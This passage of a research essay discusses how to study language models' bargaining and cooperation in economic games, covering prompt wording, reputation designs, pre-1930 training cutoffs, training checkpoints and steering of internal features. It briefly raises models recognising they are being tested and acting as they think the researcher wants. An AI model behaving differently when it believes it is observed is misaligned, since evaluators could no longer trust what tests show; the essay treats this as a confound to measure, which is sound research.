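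Some prompt changes that look neutral have large effects. In Bin Tareaf's audit, presenting the same information in another form significantly changed behaviour in 8 of 71 comparisons, while changing what the prompt told the model or how it asked for an answer did so in 56 of 111. Asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step lowered its cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by 99 percentage points. A researcher who asked for reasoning only in the more complicated conditions could easily mistake this drop for an effect of the incentives.

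### Whether the model believes the prompt

A model may not believe a promise of anonymity, so an experiment could vary the size of the audience instead of promising secrecy in one condition and publicity in another. Each prompt could say that a certain percentage of later partners will see the model's offers, with only the percentage changing between conditions.

If partners who see an offer below 50 refuse to deal, then at δ = 0.75 always offering 20 earns the following:

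| Later partners who see the record | Always offering 20 earns | Always offering 50 earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 320 | 200 |
| 25% | 260 | 200 |
| 75% | 140 | 200 |

A model that calculates the value of its reputation should change its offer as the stated chance that the next partner will learn of it rises from 25% to 75%, because equal sharing becomes profitable at 50%. A model that reacts to the presence of an audience should already offer more at 25% than at 0%. Either model may still suspect that everyone sees the record, whatever the prompt says. To check, the researcher can ask separate copies of the model how likely the next partner is to learn of the offer. Better still, the model could play many rounds with partners who do or do not have the information, and learn which from how they treat it.

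Models may also recognise that they are in an experiment and behave as they think the researcher wants. Asking them whether they recognise the experiment is a weak check, because the ability to name a game did not predict behaviour in Bin Tareaf's audit. Researchers can also put the same decision inside ordinary work, such as negotiating a delivery fee while planning an event, and compare the result with the laboratory version. If the model divides money equally only in the laboratory, its fairness there is a poor guide to how it will negotiate for users. Both versions should have the same payoffs and involve dividing something that neither side has a better claim to.

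Payoffs that exist only in the prompt raise another doubt. Einwiller and colleagues found that Gemini gave away much more when the currency was called "BTC" than when it was called "Bitcoin", although both names refer to the same currency. It also became more generous as the sums grew, whereas people become less generous. Such a model seems to respond to how an amount looks as much as to its value.

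Researchers could give the points a use by making them the model's budget for a later part of the same task. A model that needs 60 points to finish the task would then have a reason to keep them. Training the model on its winnings would give the payoffs a stronger consequence, but it would also change the model that researchers wanted to study.

### Changing what the model has read

To find out how a model came to respond as it does, researchers have to compare models with different training.

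One option is to test a model that could not have read about the games. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) describes Talkie, a model with 13 billion weights pretrained only on text from before 1930. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents a smaller model with a cutoff of 1913. Both cutoffs are decades before the first ultimatum experiment, so an equal offer from either model could not come from a memorised result, provided that no later text got into the training data. It could still come from a general norm, since people wrote about sharing long before economists studied it.

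Later text can easily get into the training data. Modern software that reads scanned pages may add facts from its own training, so Talkie's developers used older text recognition. Conversational training is another risk, because the example answers may come from a current model. Luo and colleagues addressed this by restricting the answers to vocabulary from historical documents. But the words "half each" are old, so a modern habit of equal division could pass this filter.

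Neither study tested bargaining. Yakura and colleagues had 240 people talk to Talkie or GPT-5.5 to see whether the conversation changed their views of the past. The researchers warn that no available model differs from a historical one only in its training cutoff. If Talkie offered 30 points and GPT-5.5 offered 50, the cause could be Talkie's smaller size, its different post-training, or the attitudes of people before 1930.

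A cleaner design would train two small models in the same way, but leave passages about bargaining experiments out of one model's training text and an equal amount of unrelated text out of the other's. If only the second model offered half, it probably learned to do so from those passages. If both did, the passages were unnecessary, though they might still have been sufficient on their own. Testing whether the offers come from a general norm of fair sharing would be much harder, because it would mean removing every example of fair sharing, and such examples appear throughout human writing.

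### Comparing stages of the same model

Comparisons between finished models from different companies have a similar problem. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) notes that earlier studies typically tested three to seven models from one or two companies, so they could not separate a model's behaviour from its developer's training choices. It is better to compare checkpoints, which are versions of one model saved at successive stages of its training.

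*Coopshift* compared 21 checkpoints from seven open model families. Each family had a pretrained model, a version trained on example answers, and a version trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of each checkpoint played seven games, including a donation game with three players. The table shows the average donation rate across the seven families when the copies could see up to 40 past rounds.

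| Stage | Donation most worthwhile | Donation least worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 54% | 54% |
| Trained on example answers | 16% | 13% |
| Trained further on preferences or rewards | 12% | 9% |

Cooperation was lower after post-training in all six games with two possible actions, which counts against the idea that post-training generally makes models too generous. Most of the drop in donations had already appeared after training on example answers. In several games, the later checkpoints also responded more to changes in the payoffs.

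But the pretrained models' donations hardly varied with the payoffs, and a model that failed to follow the rules could also donate about half the time. Post-training may therefore have improved the models' understanding of the game as well as changed their willingness to give. None of the seven games was an ultimatum or dictator game, so the results do not show how post-training affects offers. The last stage also differed between model families, and in one it was reinforcement learning for a mathematics model.

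Self-play causes a further problem, because changing the checkpoint also changes its partners and the history of play. In separate tests, *Coopshift* therefore gave checkpoints identical records of past play and said either that the round was the last or that more might follow. The post-trained checkpoints chose differently depending on which they were told. Applying this method to the bargaining design above would show at which training stage a model begins to offer half, and at which it begins to respond to δ or to a public record.

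Researchers could separate the effects of pretraining text and feedback by giving the filtered and unfiltered models the same feedback training and testing each before and after. If feedback raised offers by the same amount in both models, its effect would not depend on the pretraining text about bargaining. If it raised offers only in the unfiltered model, it would probably have strengthened a habit learned from that text.

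### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine the numbers a model computes while it decides. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) used two methods to do this with Llama 3.3 70B as the responder in an ultimatum game over 100 tokens.

The first was a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Another language model had labelled each feature according to the text that activates it. The ten most active features during the game included one labelled "Game theory concepts involving cooperation versus competition" and one for descriptions of experimental procedures and participants' tasks.

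This suggests that the model represented the situation as an experiment, which might not be apparent from its answers. It does not show that the recognition affected its choices. A researcher could test for an effect by suppressing the feature and checking whether the model's threshold changes, while confirming that the model still understands the rules.

The second method was a *probe*, a simple classifier that separates two kinds of case along a direction in the model's activity. Fan and colleagues labelled accepted offers "high altruism" and rejected ones "low altruism", then pushed the model along that direction, as with the control vectors described earlier. Varying the strength of the push let them set the acceptance threshold anywhere from about 30 to 60 tokens. Prompts also worked well in this game. Prompting the model to play an altruistic character lowered the threshold from about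 30 to 10, and worked examples with reasoning could move it between roughly 10 and 40.

The label "altruism" is doubtful, because a purely selfish responder would also accept every positive offer. The direction may instead represent a tendency to accept, or the size of the offer. Accepted offers are usually larger, so a probe could separate them from refused ones by detecting large numbers, and pushing the model along the direction might make it treat an offer of 20 as if it were 40. Training the probe on a single offer that the model accepts under some wordings and refuses under others would remove this difference in size. The researchers could then test whether the same push also increases how much the model gives in the dictator game, as altruism should.

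Even if a direction did represent fairness, finding it would not show where the fairness came from. Suppose one model learned equal division from novels and another learned it from being rewarded for its earnings in repeated games. Both could have a direction that raises their offers when a researcher strengthens it. Steering would show that the direction can control the finished model's behaviour, but not which kind of training produced it.

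As with the control vectors, the direction researchers strengthen may not be one that normally controls the behaviour. The altruism feature that Fan and colleagues boosted in the ultimatum game was not among the most active features when the model played without intervention. They also warn that strong steering can activate unrelated features or produce nonsense. It is therefore useful to test removing a direction as well as strengthening it. If equal offers disappear when researchers remove the direction, but not when they remove a random one of the same size, the model probably relies on the original direction to make those offers.

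Running this test on training checkpoints could provide evidence about when the disposition arose. A researcher could look for the direction in the pretrained model, before any human feedback, and test whether removing it there also lowers offers. If it does, feedback cannot have created the disposition, though it may have strengthened it. Repeating the test in a model trained without accounts of bargaining experiments would show whether the direction depends on those accounts.
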